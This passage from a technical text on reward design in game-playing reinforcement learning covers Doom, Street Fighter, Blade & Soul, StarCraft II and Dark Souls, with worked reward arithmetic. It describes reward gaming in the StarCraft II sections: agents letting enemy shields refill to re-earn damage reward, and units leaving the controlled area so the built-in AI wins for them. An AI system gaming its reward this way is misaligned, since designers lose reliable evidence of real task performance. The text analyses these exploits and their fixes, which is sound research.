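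$$w_1 \times \Delta\text{ammunition} + w_2 \times \Delta\text{health} + w_3 \times \Delta\text{kills}$$

Dosovitskiy and Koltun scaled ammunition, health and kills so that 7.5 rounds, 30 points of health and one kill each count as 1. Their usual weights were 0.5, 0.5 and 1, in that order. Suppose the agent predicts that attacking will use 3 rounds, lose 15 health and gain a kill. The attack scores −0.2 − 0.25 + 1 = 0.55. Fetching a medical kit worth 24 health scores 0.4, so the agent attacks. If the designer changes the weights to 0, 1 and 0, the attack scores −0.5 and the medical kit 0.8, so the agent fetches the kit instead, using the same network.

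This works well only if the agent has trained with varying weights. Dosovitskiy and Koltun trained one agent with their usual weights and two others with random weights that changed every episode. The table below gives the average number of kills and the health left at the end of an episode, which lasted up to a minute. Health can end below zero when the agent dies.

| Weights in the test (ammunition, health, kills) | Trained with fixed weights | Trained with random weights from 0 to 1 | Trained with random weights from −1 to 1 |
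|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 1 | 33.6 kills, 97.0 health | 31.5 kills, 96.9 health | 28.9 kills, 94.3 health |
| 0, 0, 1 | 11.5 kills, −3.7 health | 20.6 kills, 30.0 health | 24.6 kills, 70.9 health |
| 0, 1, 0 | 2.6 kills, 2.7 health | 6.6 kills, 77.8 health | 7.9 kills, 69.6 health |
| 1, 1, −1 | 0.0 kills, −2.0 health | 0.2 kills, 4.4 health | 0.0 kills, 83.6 health |

When the weights were set to 0, 0 and 1, so that only kills counted, all three agents got fewer kills than with the usual weights. This is probably because the predictions reach only 3.7 seconds ahead. Health and ammunition make later kills possible, so giving them some weight compensates for the short range of the predictions. The agent trained with fixed weights finished with almost no ammunition and usually died. It had not been trained with these weights, which is probably why its kills fell the most.

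Dosovitskiy and Koltun also trained agents in mazes with varying wall textures. An agent that predicted all three quantities averaged 22.6 kills, and one that predicted only kills averaged 10.3. This is the most direct evidence in these experiments that signals beyond kills help. But an agent that predicts only kills can't consider its health when it chooses an action, so part of the gap may come from the agents' different goals rather than from better learning.

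Designers now also use adjustable weights to control an agent's style. In *Coachable Agents for Interactive Gameplay* (2026), damage of any kind has a fixed weight of 0.03, while the weight for the melee style, which rewards damage in close combat, can range from −0.375 to 7.5.

Dosovitskiy and Koltun entered their agent, IntelAct, in the 2016 tournament on maps the entrants had not seen. It won with a score of 256, and Arnold came second with 164. IntelAct died 83 times and Arnold only 5, but the score didn't count deaths unless they were suicides. Arnold's designers had also programmed it to crouch at all times, which gave it an advantage because none of the other agents could aim up or down.

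In 2017, the organisers disabled crouching and made agents wait ten seconds after each death, partly to encourage survival over reckless killing. A new version of Arnold won with 275, and IntelAct came third with 221. These results compare whole systems, including hand-programmed behaviour, so they don't show which reward design was better.

### Penalties and limits in newer Doom tasks

These agents are now historical, but researchers still use ViZDoom to test ways of discouraging wasteful or harmful shooting. *Player-1* (2026) includes a simple map where the agent gains 106 points for killing a target, loses 5 for each shot and loses 1 for each tick of the game clock. An agent that needs ten shots and 50 ticks to kill the target still finishes with 6 points. Because of the time penalty, an agent that never fires loses at least 150 points, since an episode allows 150 decisions and each takes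 at least one tick.

Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy (2025), in *HASARD*, keep harm out of the reward altogether. In one of their six ViZDoom tasks, an agent with a rocket launcher earns reward by destroying distant moving targets. Harming the neutral characters nearby adds to a separate count, the cost. The agent has to find the policy $\pi$ with the highest expected reward $V_r$ while keeping its expected cost $V_c$ within a limit $\xi$:

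$$\max_{\pi} V_r^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^{\pi} \le \xi$$

An ordinary penalty would let the agent trade harm for reward. If each target were worth 1 and harming a neutral character subtracted 2, a rocket that hit three targets and one neutral character would still add 1 to the reward, and the agent could repeat this indefinitely. With a limit on harm, extra targets can't make up for harm beyond that limit. Tomilin and colleagues tested six existing methods and found major shortcomings in how they balanced performance against the limit.

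## Street Fighter: how the weights on damage set the style of play

*Street Fighter* is a series of arcade games in which two characters fight until one has no health left or time runs out. A designer who rewards damage in such a game has to decide how heavily to weight damage dealt relative to damage taken. That ratio determines which exchanges of blows are worthwhile for the agent, and so whether it tends to rush in or hold back.

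### Three points taken for one dealt

*FightLadder* includes *Street Fighter II* and *III* and offers two rewards. The sparse one is +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Its designers found that agents could not learn to play well from this alone, so they train them with a dense reward:

$$r = \alpha\,[\lambda \times (\text{damage dealt}) - (\text{damage taken}) + \text{bonus}]$$

The bonus comes at the end and is positive for the winner and negative for the loser. The factor $\alpha$ multiplies the whole reward, so it changes the scale of the rewards but not the ranking of the agent's policies. The weight $\lambda$ sets the value of damage dealt relative to damage taken. Its default is 3 for *Street Fighter II* and 1 for *Street Fighter III*.

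Suppose the agent deals 10 points of damage and takes 25. With $\lambda = 1$, its reward is 10 − 25 = −15. With $\lambda = 3$, its reward is 30 − 25 = 5, and would be zero if it took 30 damage. An agent with 100 health that keeps making this trade is knocked out after dealing only 40 damage. With $\lambda = 3$, its total reward is still 3 × 40 − 100 = 20, excluding $\alpha$ and the bonus, while an agent that blocks every attack and never strikes earns nothing.

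A loss penalty above 20 would reverse that order if the agent gave later rewards their full weight, but it discounts them steeply. By default, it makes a decision every eight frames, or 7.5 times a second, with a discount factor of 0.94, so a reward's weight halves with about every 1.5 seconds of delay, compared with 14 seconds in *Blade & Soul*. Ten seconds before a round ends, the final bonus or penalty has about 1% of its full weight, so a loss penalty would have to be about 2,000 to offset 20 points of immediate reward.

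### When both fighters profit from a brawl

A game is zero-sum if one player's gain always equals the other's loss. The sparse reward has this property, but the dense one may not. If one fighter deals $x$ points of damage and the other deals $y$, their damage rewards add up to

$$(\lambda x - y) + (\lambda y - x) = (\lambda - 1)(x + y)$$

With $\lambda = 1$, the fighters' rewards sum to zero. With $\lambda = 3$, every point of damage adds 2 to their combined reward. Suppose an attack deals 10 points of damage and provokes a counterattack that deals 20. With $\lambda = 1$, the attacker loses 10 points of reward and the defender gains 10. With $\lambda = 3$, the attacker gains 10 and the defender gains 50, so the attacker is rewarded even though it takes more damage than it deals.

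This matters in self-play because both copies of the agent receive the same kind of reward. Suppose two copies trade blows until one is knocked out and the other has 10 health left. Before any bonus, the winner earns 210 and the loser 170, an average of 190. If they fight cautiously instead, time might run out after one has dealt 25 damage and the other 15. They would earn 60 and 20, an average of 40. Each copy wins half of its rounds either way, but the average reward for brawling is nearly five times as high. Both copies can therefore drift towards brawling, which leaves the agent with little practice against patient opponents.

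The agent also loses a guarantee against exploitation. Ding (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning* that when only winning counts, these games have at least one Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies from which neither player can gain by switching alone. Because the game is zero-sum, no opponent can exploit a player who follows an equilibrium policy. With $\lambda = 3$, an equilibrium only means that no opponent can raise its own shaped reward by switching. A human who cares only about winning may give up damage reward to beat the agent with a style it has rarely met.

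Designers can make the rewards zero-sum again by subtracting the opponent's reward from the agent's, as OpenAI did in *Dota 2*, but an agent may still earn more reward with a strategy that wins less often.

### Winning more often and earning less

*FightLadder* claims that, of any two policies, the one with the higher win rate also has the higher expected dense reward. Ding, who helped design the environment, repeats this claim in 2026.

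The claim is true of a single knockout. If the winner has $h$ health left, its damage reward is $(\lambda + 1)h$ higher than the loser's, and the bonus widens the gap. But the average reward over many rounds also depends on how close each win or loss is.

Two hypothetical policies, P and Q, face the same opponent. All fighters start with 100 health, and $\lambda$ is 3. P narrowly wins 60% of its rounds and loses the rest badly. Q wins only half of its rounds, but it takes no damage in those wins and narrowly loses the rest.

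| Result | Share of rounds | Damage dealt | Damage taken | Reward before bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P wins | 60% | 100 | 90 | 210 |
| P loses | 40% | 20 | 100 | −40 |
| Q wins | 50% | 100 | 0 | 300 |
| Q loses | 50% | 90 | 100 | 170 |

On average, P earns 0.6 × 210 − 0.4 × 40 = 110 per round and Q earns 235, so training would favour Q, although P wins more often. P's win rate is 10 percentage points higher, so the bonus can correct this only if the win bonus exceeds the loss bonus by more than 125 / 0.1 = 1,250. That is over four times the 300 points available for emptying the opponent's health bar. Discounting would usually raise the requirement, because the bonus comes at the end of the round.

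P earns less than the opponent it usually beats. The opponent earns 170 when it narrowly loses to P and 280 when it wins, for an average of 214, while P averages 110. The bonuses here have to differ by more than 520 for the better fighter to earn the higher reward.

*FightLadder* uses a bonus that depends on health but does not state the bonus's size. For comparison, the basic reward in *Blade & Soul*, rescaled to 100 health, is 100 for a win and −100 for a loss.

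A bonus that depends on health can also make the problem worse. Suppose the winner gains $k$ points for each point of health it has left, and the loser loses the same number of points. P's average bonus is then 0.6 × 10$k$ − 0.4 × 80$k$ = −26$k$, and Q's is 0.5 × 100$k$ − 0.5 × 10$k$ = 45$k$, so raising $k$ extends Q's lead.

Lowering $\lambda$ would not solve the problem either. Q deals 27 more points of damage per round than P and takes 44 fewer, so with a fixed bonus the required difference is 270$\lambda$ + 440. It falls from 1,250 when $\lambda$ is 3 to 710 when $\lambda$ is 1, and to 440 when $\lambda$ is 0 and damage dealt earns nothing.

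Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026) report in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?* that the default settings lower two reward coefficients during training, "dense" from 3 to 1 and "aggressive" from 1 to 0. They don't say which symbols in the formula these names refer to. If either coefficient is $\lambda$, damage dealt counts for less, relative to damage taken, as training goes on. The reward would then be dynamic and bad trades would become less attractive, but Q could still come out ahead of P.

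Another option is to count damage only when the agent loses. *Reinforcement Learning Environment with LLM-Controlled Adversary in D&D 5th Edition Combat* (2025) trains an agent for fights in the tabletop role-playing game *Dungeons & Dragons*. A win earns 10, and the penalty for a loss depends on how much health the enemy has left. The paper reports that this sped up learning. If the penalty is 10 times the enemy's remaining share of health, any win earns more than any loss. Even so, Q would average more than P despite winning less often, with 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 1 = 4.5 against 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8.

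P and Q are extreme cases. If all policies won and lost by the same margins, the claim would hold, because the policy that won more often would always earn more. Potential-based shaping would rank policies correctly whatever their margins, but the damage reward does so only when their margins are similar enough.

### Beating the computer and losing to low kicks

In the single-player version of *Street Fighter II*, the agent plays Ryu and has to defeat twelve computer-controlled characters of increasing difficulty. It sees only the screen image. *FightLadder* trained it with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and chose each opponent with a probability proportional to how often the agent lost to it. If the agent won 90% of its matches against one character and 40% against another, it met the second six times as often.

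After 20 epochs of 10 million steps each, the agent won nearly every match against each character and completed more than 60% of full games. If the matches were independent and one loss ended the game, completing 60% would require a win rate of about 96% per match. According to Ding, the agent did better than human players with hours of experience. Letting it perform each special move as a single action did not significantly improve its results, and Ding notes that an agent that uses special moves constantly leaves itself open to attack.

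But beating the built-in opponents is weak evidence of skill. Nguyen and colleagues trained Ryu agents against the game's built-in Ryu, using the environment's default reward, and varied how often the agents could choose an action. An agent that chose every four frames won 74% of 100 games, and one that chose every eight frames won 89%. An agent that chose only once a second, too rarely to react to most attacks, won all 100.

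Other agents in the experiment could choose how long to hold each action. Nguyen and colleagues examined one of these and found that it mostly held its actions for a long time and kept repeating the same few moves. It did not react faster when it was low on health or close to its opponent. The damage part of the reward also counts every point of health equally, whether the agent has 100 left or 10, but Nguyen and colleagues attribute the slow reactions to a weakness in the built-in opponents. These opponents are vulnerable to repeated moves, and an agent that makes fewer decisions discovers this more easily.

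These tricks rarely worked on other characters. The once-a-second agent lost all 20 of its games against each of seven characters it had not trained on, although it won 70% against Ken. The full-game agent had trained against all twelve characters, so it could not rely on a trick that worked only against Ryu. It may still have learned to exploit a different weakness in each character.

An opponent that learns is a better test. *FightLadder* let agents control both fighters and compared five training methods. Two of the methods trained a pair of agents against each other, and the other three used a larger population of agents that included earlier versions. The longest runs took about 700 million steps. When the researchers ranked the resulting agents together with the built-in opponents, most of the agents still lost to those opponents, and only a few of the best did better.

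The researchers then froze the best agent from each method and trained a new agent just to beat it. These exploiters won 88% to 100% of their matches. The comparison also included an agent that had trained only against the computer.

Human players, who acted at the same rate as the agents, also won. According to *FightLadder*, they preferred to defend and counterattack rather than attack all the time. The agents blocked some attacks, but people could beat them fairly consistently by staying in a defensive posture and kicking low at the right moment. This worked against agents trained with every method.

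An agent that gains reward from taking 25 damage to deal 10 would be an easy target for a counterattack, so these defeats fit what the formula predicts for $\lambda = 3$. They do not show that the reward was the cause, because the researchers did not train matching agents with different weights. The agents may have lost because they had practised against too few styles or had not trained for long enough. The environment lets users control an agent's aggressiveness through the weights, but its designers report no test of how well this works. More recent work on duels does not appear to test this either. Nguyen and colleagues, for example, changed the timing of the agents' decisions and kept the default reward.

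### Three fighting styles in Blade & Soul

Oh and colleagues varied the weights for their three *Blade & Soul* agents. The defensive agent's reward weighted its own health against its opponent's 6 to 4, a $\lambda$ of about 0.67, so an exchange of blows earned it a positive reward only if it dealt more than 1.5 points of damage for each point it took.

The aggressive and balanced agents both had equal weights on health ($\lambda = 1$). They differed in their penalties for time and distance, and the aggressive agent's distance penalty was ten times as large as the balanced agent's. At any moment, the aggressive agent's remaining time penalties total at most 0.008 / 0.005 = 1.6 after discounting, the same as the penalty for losing 16% of its health. These penalties encourage the agent to attack early and stay close, but unlike a large $\lambda$, they don't reward bad trades of damage.

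Two professional players tested the agents before the game's 2018 World Championship, and three others faced them at the event. All fighters belonged to the same class and had the same skills. The researchers delayed the agents' actions by an average of 230 milliseconds to match professionals' reaction time. The table also includes 1,000 matches per style against a baseline agent, which had only the basic reward for health and winning and trained against its own earlier versions.

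| | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate against the baseline agent | 59.5% | 63.8% | 63.2% |
| Wins and losses in the pre-test | 9–1 | 4–5 | 5–3 |
| Wins and losses at the championship | 2–0 | 1–2 | 0–2 |
| Total against professionals | 11–1 | 5–7 | 5–5 |

The agents won 62% of these 34 matches against professionals. *A Comprehensive Review of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Video Games* (2025) reports this as their win rate at the championship, but they won only three of seven matches there.

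The aggressive agent did best against people and worst against the baseline agent, so the value of a style depends on the opponent. The researchers learned from interviews after the pre-test that human players often need a short break between exchanges, which the aggressive agent never gave them and a computer opponent doesn't need. The human results come from only five players, and the two in the pre-test chose how often to face each style, so the exact percentages mean little. Still, the gap between 11–1 and 5–7 is larger than chance alone would usually produce.

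In *Street Fighter II*, by contrast, people beat the agents by waiting for them to attack. One possible reason is that the aggressive agent in *Blade & Soul* lost as much reward for a point of damage taken as it gained for a point dealt, so it had to keep up the pressure without taking more damage than it dealt. But the two projects differed in many other ways. The *Blade & Soul* agents received exact information about health, distance and skills instead of a screen image, and they trained for two weeks, equivalent to four years of play.

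All three styles beat the baseline agent, but the reward weights may not be the reason. The three agents had also practised against a shared pool of opponents that contained earlier versions of every style. To measure the pool's effect, Oh and colleagues trained a second set of agents with the same three rewards, but each agent played only earlier versions of itself. They then tested agents from both sets against versions from the second set with a different style.

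| Opponents in training | Aggressive | Balanced | Defensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three styles | 64.8% | 79.6% | 75.3% |
| Own style only | 64.7% | 72.1% | 56.5% |

The shared pool raised the defensive agent's win rate by almost 19 percentage points and made no real difference to the aggressive agent's. Oh and colleagues explain that an opponent has to fight back when an aggressive agent attacks, whatever the opponent's style. The aggressive agent therefore has much the same kind of fight against every opponent. A defensive agent that trains only against other defensive agents rarely faces a sustained attack, so it is poorly prepared for one.

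## StarCraft II: agents that let enemy shields refill

In a round of *Street Fighter II*, health only goes down, so an agent can earn the damage reward for each point only once. In the strategy game *StarCraft II*, units of the Protoss, one of the game's three races, have shields that refill after a while without taking damage, like the enemy's shield in the duel calculated by hand. Agents in a widely used set of test battles learned to let these shields refill so they could earn reward for damaging them again.

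### One agent for each soldier

*The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced those battles as a benchmark, called SMAC, to test how well agents learn to cooperate. A full game of *StarCraft II* involves gathering resources and constructing buildings, but SMAC leaves this out and begins with two small armies facing each other. A separate agent controls each unit in one army, while the game's built-in AI controls the other army with hand-written rules. At each step, an agent can move in one of four directions, attack an enemy within range, or stop. It observes the health, shields and positions of nearby units, but not the rest of the map.

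A battle ends when one army is dead or time runs out, and running out of time counts as a defeat. The goal is the highest possible win rate. To win, the agents have to learn techniques that human players also practise, such as focus fire and kiting. In focus fire, several units attack the same enemy until it dies, which stops its attacks sooner than if they spread their fire over several enemies. In kiting, units make an enemy chase them while keeping enough distance to take little damage.

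All agents on a team receive the same reward, so an agent that contributes nothing to a kill gets as much as the one that lands the last hit. Some later methods learn a separate reward for each agent.

### A planned maximum of 20 points

SMAC uses a shaped reward by default, though it also offers a sparse reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. According to Samvelyan and colleagues, the shaped reward can include damage dealt and received, deaths on either side, and the result of the battle. Users can change its terms and weights, but the designers strongly discourage tuning them separately for each battle.

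Michalski, Christianos and Albrecht (2023) rebuilt SMAC as *SMAClite*, a lighter program that runs without *StarCraft II*. They describe the default reward as the health and shield points removed from enemies, plus 10 for each enemy killed and 200 for winning. It includes no penalty for damage taken, so $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 0 in the general formula for damage rewards. An agent's own losses matter only because they make further damage and a win less likely. This suits a battle in which seven agents face 32 Banelings, units that explode when they reach a target. The agents have to spread out and sacrifice themselves, and a penalty for lost health would discourage this.

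SMAC then divides the reward by the total available in the battle and multiplies it by 20. If the enemies start with $H$ points of health and shield in total and there are $n$ of them, the reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{20}{H + 10n + 200}\,\big(\text{damage} + 10 \times \text{kills} + 200 \times \text{win}\big)$$

This scaling doesn't affect which behaviour earns the most reward within a battle. It keeps the planned total the same in every battle, but the share that comes from winning varies a great deal. The table below gives the figures for four of SMAC's enemy armies. A Marine has 45 health, a Zergling has 35, and a Zealot, a Protoss unit, has 100 health and a 50-point shield.

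| Enemy army | Points for damage | Points for kills | Points for winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 Marines | 7.4 | 1.6 | 11.0 |
| 3 Zealots | 13.2 | 0.9 | 5.9 |
| 24 Zerglings | 13.1 | 3.8 | 3.1 |
| 64 Zerglings | 14.5 | 4.2 | 1.3 |

The 200-point bonus makes up more than half of the total reward against three Marines. Against 64 Zerglings, it equals the reward for damaging and killing only four or five of them.

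### Hitting the same shield again

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of anecdotes about unexpected behaviour by AI systems, includes a first-hand account from Mikayel Samvelyan. When his team's agents could have killed Protoss units, they held back, waited for the shields to recover, and attacked again. Repeating this earned more reward than finishing the battle, much as an agent in the boat-racing game CoastRunners kept circling to hit targets that reappeared.

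Samvelyan gives no match lengths, returns or win rates, so we can't tell how often the agents did this or whether they still won. But under the reward weights, letting shields refill could increase an agent's total reward. Three Zealots have 450 points of health and shield between them. With 30 for the kills and 200 for the win, the planned total is 680, and each raw point is worth 20/680, or about 0.029, after scaling. Stripping a refilled shield earns another 50 raw points, or about 1.5 after scaling. The win bonus is worth about 5.9 after scaling, so stripping four refilled shields earns as much as winning.

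The agents can collect this reward and still win. Suppose two Zealots are dead and the third has 10 health and no shield. The final hit would earn 10 for damage, 10 for the kill and 200 for the win, a total of 220 raw points. If the agents let the shield refill first, they can earn an extra 50 for damaging it and still collect the 220. Without discounting, waiting raises the expected total reward as long as it adds less than a 23% risk of losing the battle (50/220).

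Discounting reduces the benefit of waiting. Samvelyan and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99. If the agents wait $n$ steps and then strip the shield and kill the Zealot almost at once, the reward is worth about $0.99^n \times 270$, which exceeds 220 only if $n$ is 20 or less. A step in SMAClite covers half a second of game time, so waiting is worthwhile only if the shield refills within about ten seconds.

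A team can shorten or avoid the wait by attacking another enemy while a shield refills. Suppose all three Zealots have lost their shields but still have full health. The rest of the battle is worth 530: 300 for damage, 30 for kills and 200 for the win. If one shield refills while the team attacks the other two Zealots, and the team deals 10 damage per step, removing that shield again takes five extra steps. Removing it earns about 49 after discounting, but the delay reduces the value of the remaining reward by at most 26. The team therefore gains from letting the shield refill, as long as this doesn't make it much more likely to lose.

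This gives the agents a reason to avoid focus fire, one of the techniques SMAC was designed to test. Killing the Zealots one at a time gives each shield little time to recover. Switching between them lets the shields refill, so the agents can earn more reward by damaging them again. The Zealots left alive keep attacking, but the reward doesn't penalize the agents for taking damage.

Michalski and colleagues note that the return can exceed 20 because health and shields regenerate. A team that wins after stripping one fully refilled shield gets 21.5. Unusually high returns are therefore a warning sign of farming, but they don't prove it, since a shield can also recover while the agents kite an enemy for good reasons. A return below 20 doesn't rule out farming either. A team that strips all three shields, lets each refill twice and strips it again each time earns 13.2 even if it never kills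 a Zealot, while a team that kills two Zealots and then loses without damaging the third earns only 9.4.

This matters when researchers judge agents by their returns, as Michalski and colleagues did when comparing algorithms in SMAClite. A team that farms before winning would look better than one that wins directly. Researchers could detect the farming from match length and total damage, as in the duel.

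### A repair without a published formula

Dharna and colleagues write that SMAC's designers patched the shield exploit, but they don't explain how. Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) report that *SMACv2*, a newer version of the challenge, changed the reward to fix a bug that let agents receive reward when enemies healed. If both accounts are right, the earlier patch didn't remove every way that healing could produce reward. Michalski and colleagues' 2023 description of the original SMAC also still allowed for returns above 20.

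The description in *SMACv2* could refer to two different faults. The reward may have counted the healing itself as damage, so that agents earned points while a shield refilled and again when they removed it. Or the healing may have earned nothing by itself but given the agents more damage to deal. No longer rewarding the healing itself would not fix the second fault, because a team facing three Zealots could still earn 1.5 points after each full refill by removing the shields again.

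Subtracting reward as the shield refills would remove nearly all of the gain, as it did in the duel calculated by hand. A designer could also reward damage only when it brings an enemy's combined health and shield to a new low. The agents could then earn reward for each of a Zealot's 150 points only once, and the return could never exceed 20. They would need to observe the lowest value so far to tell whether a hit would earn reward.

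A fix that covers only Protoss shields would also be too narrow, because some other units in *StarCraft II* constantly regenerate health, and some armies include a Medivac, a unit that heals its teammates. Agents rewarded for every point of damage can earn more reward by leaving the Medivac alive and attacking the units it heals.

### Plenty of damage but no win

If enemies can't recover, the default reward before discounting is 20 points for every win and less for every loss. But as in *Street Fighter*, a policy that loses narrowly can still earn more on average than one that wins slightly more often but otherwise loses badly. Agents can also fail to find a way to win.

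In a battle named "corridor", six agents controlling Zealots face 24 Zerglings. The Zealots should first walk to a narrow passage and block it so that the Zerglings can't surround them. Samvelyan and colleagues trained agents with three algorithms, 12 times each. After 10 million steps, the median win rate was zero for all three. The agents had learned only to damage the Zerglings, without moving to the passage first.

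With the default weights, a team that kills half of the Zerglings but loses the battle gets 8.4 of the 20 points. Walking to the passage earns no points by itself, and a team that reaches it but doesn't block it properly may do worse than one that attacks at once. The agents would therefore have to learn several parts of the plan together before it earned them more points.

Most runs failed, but one won 75% of its test battles, so the reward didn't make winning impossible to learn. That run used QMIX, an algorithm that trains the agents as a team but lets each act on its own observations. Samvelyan and colleagues think the agents needed a better way to explore. Better exploration could help in corridor, where a win earns more reward than a defeat. Against a refilling shield, it could make the problem worse, because the agents might find ways to delay the win that earn more reward.

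QMIX did well in many other battles. Three Stalkers, which are long-range Protoss units, had a median win rate of 100% against three Zealots, 95% against four and 31% against five. The designers suspect that the battles against five Zealots were harder to learn from because they lasted longer, making it difficult to tell which actions had helped. Farming shields until time ran out would also lead to a low win rate, but the designers did not mention farming when they described how these agents played. They reported better kiting in some situations than against four Zealots.

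### Winning by leaving the battlefield

Rewarding agents only for winning would remove the incentive to farm shields. Jakob Foerster, another of SMAC's designers, says in *AI Finds A Way* that the team tried training without reward shaping. The rewards rose, and the researchers thought the agents were learning to fight. When they looked at the agents' behaviour, they found that the units were running out of the area where the agents could control them, and the game's built-in AI was then taking over and fighting for them.

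The sparse reward did not prevent this because it depends only on which army wins, not on who controls that army. The agents acted in ways that led to victories, and they received the correct reward for winning. But in the shield exploit, the reward itself was wrong because it could favour a delay over a win.

Leaving the area was probably also much easier to learn than fighting. For example, suppose beginners win one battle in 1,000 when they fight. They wander out of the area in one battle in 50, and the built-in AI then wins half of those battles. About ten of every eleven wins would follow an exit, so the sparse reward would mainly reinforce leaving. A similar problem arises in the game Pommerman, where agents often win early on because their opponents blow themselves up.

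Agents can learn to leave even if leaving isn't the best strategy. In a battle between equal armies, the built-in AI might win about half the time against itself, which gives an average sparse reward of 0. A team that always loses gets −1, so leaving is a large improvement. A team that fights well could do better still. QMIX agents with the damage reward had a median win rate of 100% in battles between equal groups of three or eight Marines. But a team that reliably wins half of its battles may have to get worse before it learns to win nearly all of them.

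A damage reward would have rewarded beginners for fighting even before their first win, but it might not have stopped them from leaving. The default reward counts the health that enemies lose, so if it continued after the built-in AI took over, the team would also earn reward for the AI's attacks. Potential-based shaping would not rule out the exploit either, because if leaving is the best policy without shaping, it is still the best policy with it.

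According to Dharna and colleagues, Samvelyan's team changed how the boundary worked so that the built-in AI could no longer intervene. The team therefore didn't need to add a penalty for leaving or decide how large it should be. They took a similar approach to idle units, which in *StarCraft II* automatically fight back when an enemy attacks them. SMAC turns this off for the agents' units, so a team can't win or collect damage reward by standing still and letting the game choose its targets.

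Foerster's account shows only that removing the damage reward didn't make the agents learn to fight. It doesn't show that sparse rewards work worse than dense ones in SMAC, because he gives no win rates and doesn't say what the sparse reward achieved after the boundary change. The corridor results also don't show which reward works better, because Samvelyan and colleagues did not report a matching run with the sparse reward.

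Agents can also earn damage reward through an enemy's own actions. Ellis and colleagues found that in battles with many enemy Banelings, agents learned to spread out and hide in corners, which could win the battle if the Banelings exploded. If the reward counts all the health that enemies lose, agents are also rewarded for these explosions. Spreading out is the intended solution in the original battle against 32 Banelings, but the designers of *SMACv2* wanted to test a wider range of skills, so they gave each unit in a Zerg army only a 10% chance of being a Baneling.

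Agents can also win often while barely responding to the battle. Each battle in the original SMAC always starts with the same units in the same places. Ellis and colleagues trained agents that could observe only the current time step and their own identity. In several battles, these agents won as often as agents with full observations, so they could win by repeating a memorised sequence of actions. *SMACv2* varies the units and their starting positions, and agents with the same limited observations failed to learn a good policy in any of its battles.

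## Dark Souls: a damage signal too weak to learn from

In the action game *Dark Souls: Remastered*, the reward for damage was so small that agents may have learned almost nothing from it. Gezgin and colleagues made each of the game's 22 boss fights, long duels against unusually strong enemies, a separate task in the Dark Souls Learning Environment (DSLE). About four times a second, the agent chooses one of 14 actions, such as attacking, rolling or healing. A fight ends when the boss or the player dies, or after 7,200 steps.

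### Thirteen wins in 4,440 fights

Gezgin and colleagues trained agents with PPO and with DQN, a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network instead of a table. Both types of agent saw only a small grey image of the screen. DSLE read the exact health of both fighters from the game's memory and used it to calculate the reward:

$$r = -0.001 + \Delta h_b - 0.25\,\Delta h_p + 100 \times (\text{win}) - 10 \times (\text{death})$$

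Here $\Delta h_b$ is the fraction of the boss's health that the agent removes during the step, and $\Delta h_p$ is the fraction of its own health that it loses. "Win" and "death" are 1 when they happen and 0 otherwise.

The table shows the results against the Asylum Demon, the tutorial boss. The script heals when its health drops below 40% and otherwise alternates between stepping forward and attacking. SCOPE is an evolutionary method with its own scoring formula.

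| Method | Fights | Wins | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 100 | 0 | 0% |
| Script | 100 | 63 | 63% |
| PPO | 1,971 | 5 | 0.25% |
| DQN | 2,469 | 8 | 0.32% |
| SCOPE | 5,000 | 1,065 | 21% |

No method won a fight against any of the other four bosses in the test. The PPO and DQN agents may not have been better than random play at beating the Asylum Demon. An agent that wins 0.3% of its fights would lose 100 in a row about three quarters of the time.

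Each training run lasted 100,000 steps, or about seven hours of game time. The runs took between 9 and 41 hours to complete, partly because the game has to reload after every fight. The average reward per fight stayed near −10 throughout. Gezgin and colleagues explain that the agents almost never received the reward of 100 for winning, so they mostly got a small reward for damage and a large penalty for dying.

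### A full health bar for a tenth of a death

Removing all of a boss's health earns 1, a tenth of the death penalty and a hundredth of the win bonus. In *Blade & Soul*, a win was worth one full health bar, but here it is worth a hundred. This leaves little reason to delay a win and farm damage, but it also means that a losing agent learns little from how well it fought. An agent that dies within ten seconds without landing a hit gets about −10.3. One that fights for a minute and dies with the boss on 1% health gets

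$$0.99 - 0.25 - 0.24 - 10 = -9.5$$

The death penalty obscures this difference because Gezgin and colleagues used a discount factor of 0.99, which makes the penalty smaller the later the agent dies. Without discounting, every losing agent would receive the same penalty of 10. With it, the penalty as measured from the start of the fight is 6.7 for dying after ten seconds and 6.4 for dying after eleven. Surviving one more second therefore improves the agent's return by about 0.26, as much as removing a quarter of the boss's health.

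Against the Capra Demon, which attacks in a cramped arena with two dogs, the script removed only about 7 of the boss's 771 health points, for a reward of 0.009. Dying even a second earlier or later by chance changes the return far more than this, so an agent would need many fights to learn that its hits had helped.

### When staying away beats fighting

The death penalty could also teach an agent to avoid the boss. If the agent can stay out of reach for all 7,200 steps (half an hour of game time), it loses 7.2 in reward without discounting, less than it would lose by dying in a close fight. The next table repeats the comparison with the discount factor used in training, for fights that last a minute and in which both sides lose health at a steady rate.

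| | No discounting | Discount factor 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Stay away for 7,200 steps | −7.2 | −0.1 |
| Die with the boss on 1% health | −9.5 | −0.7 |
| Win with half health left | 100.6 | 9.3 |

With discounting, an agent that stays away from the boss loses almost nothing, because the step penalties add up to at most 0.001/0.01 = 0.1. If the agent removes half of the boss's health in an average defeat, fighting is better than staying away only if it wins more than about 8% of the time. Without discounting, the threshold is about 2.5%. The PPO and DQN agents won far less often than that.

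Discounting also rewards an agent for putting off a death it can't prevent. When the agent is about to die, surviving one more step reduces the penalty by 1%, or 0.1. To earn that much by attacking, it would have to remove a tenth of the boss's health in a single step.

These figures describe the agents' incentives, not their behaviour. The agents learned too little to show such avoidance, and escaping a boss for half an hour would take considerable skill. Against Chaos Witch Quelaag, agents survived for about a minute and did almost no damage, but Gezgin and colleagues attribute this to the boss, who approaches slowly and kills the agents with lava and ranged attacks before they reach her.

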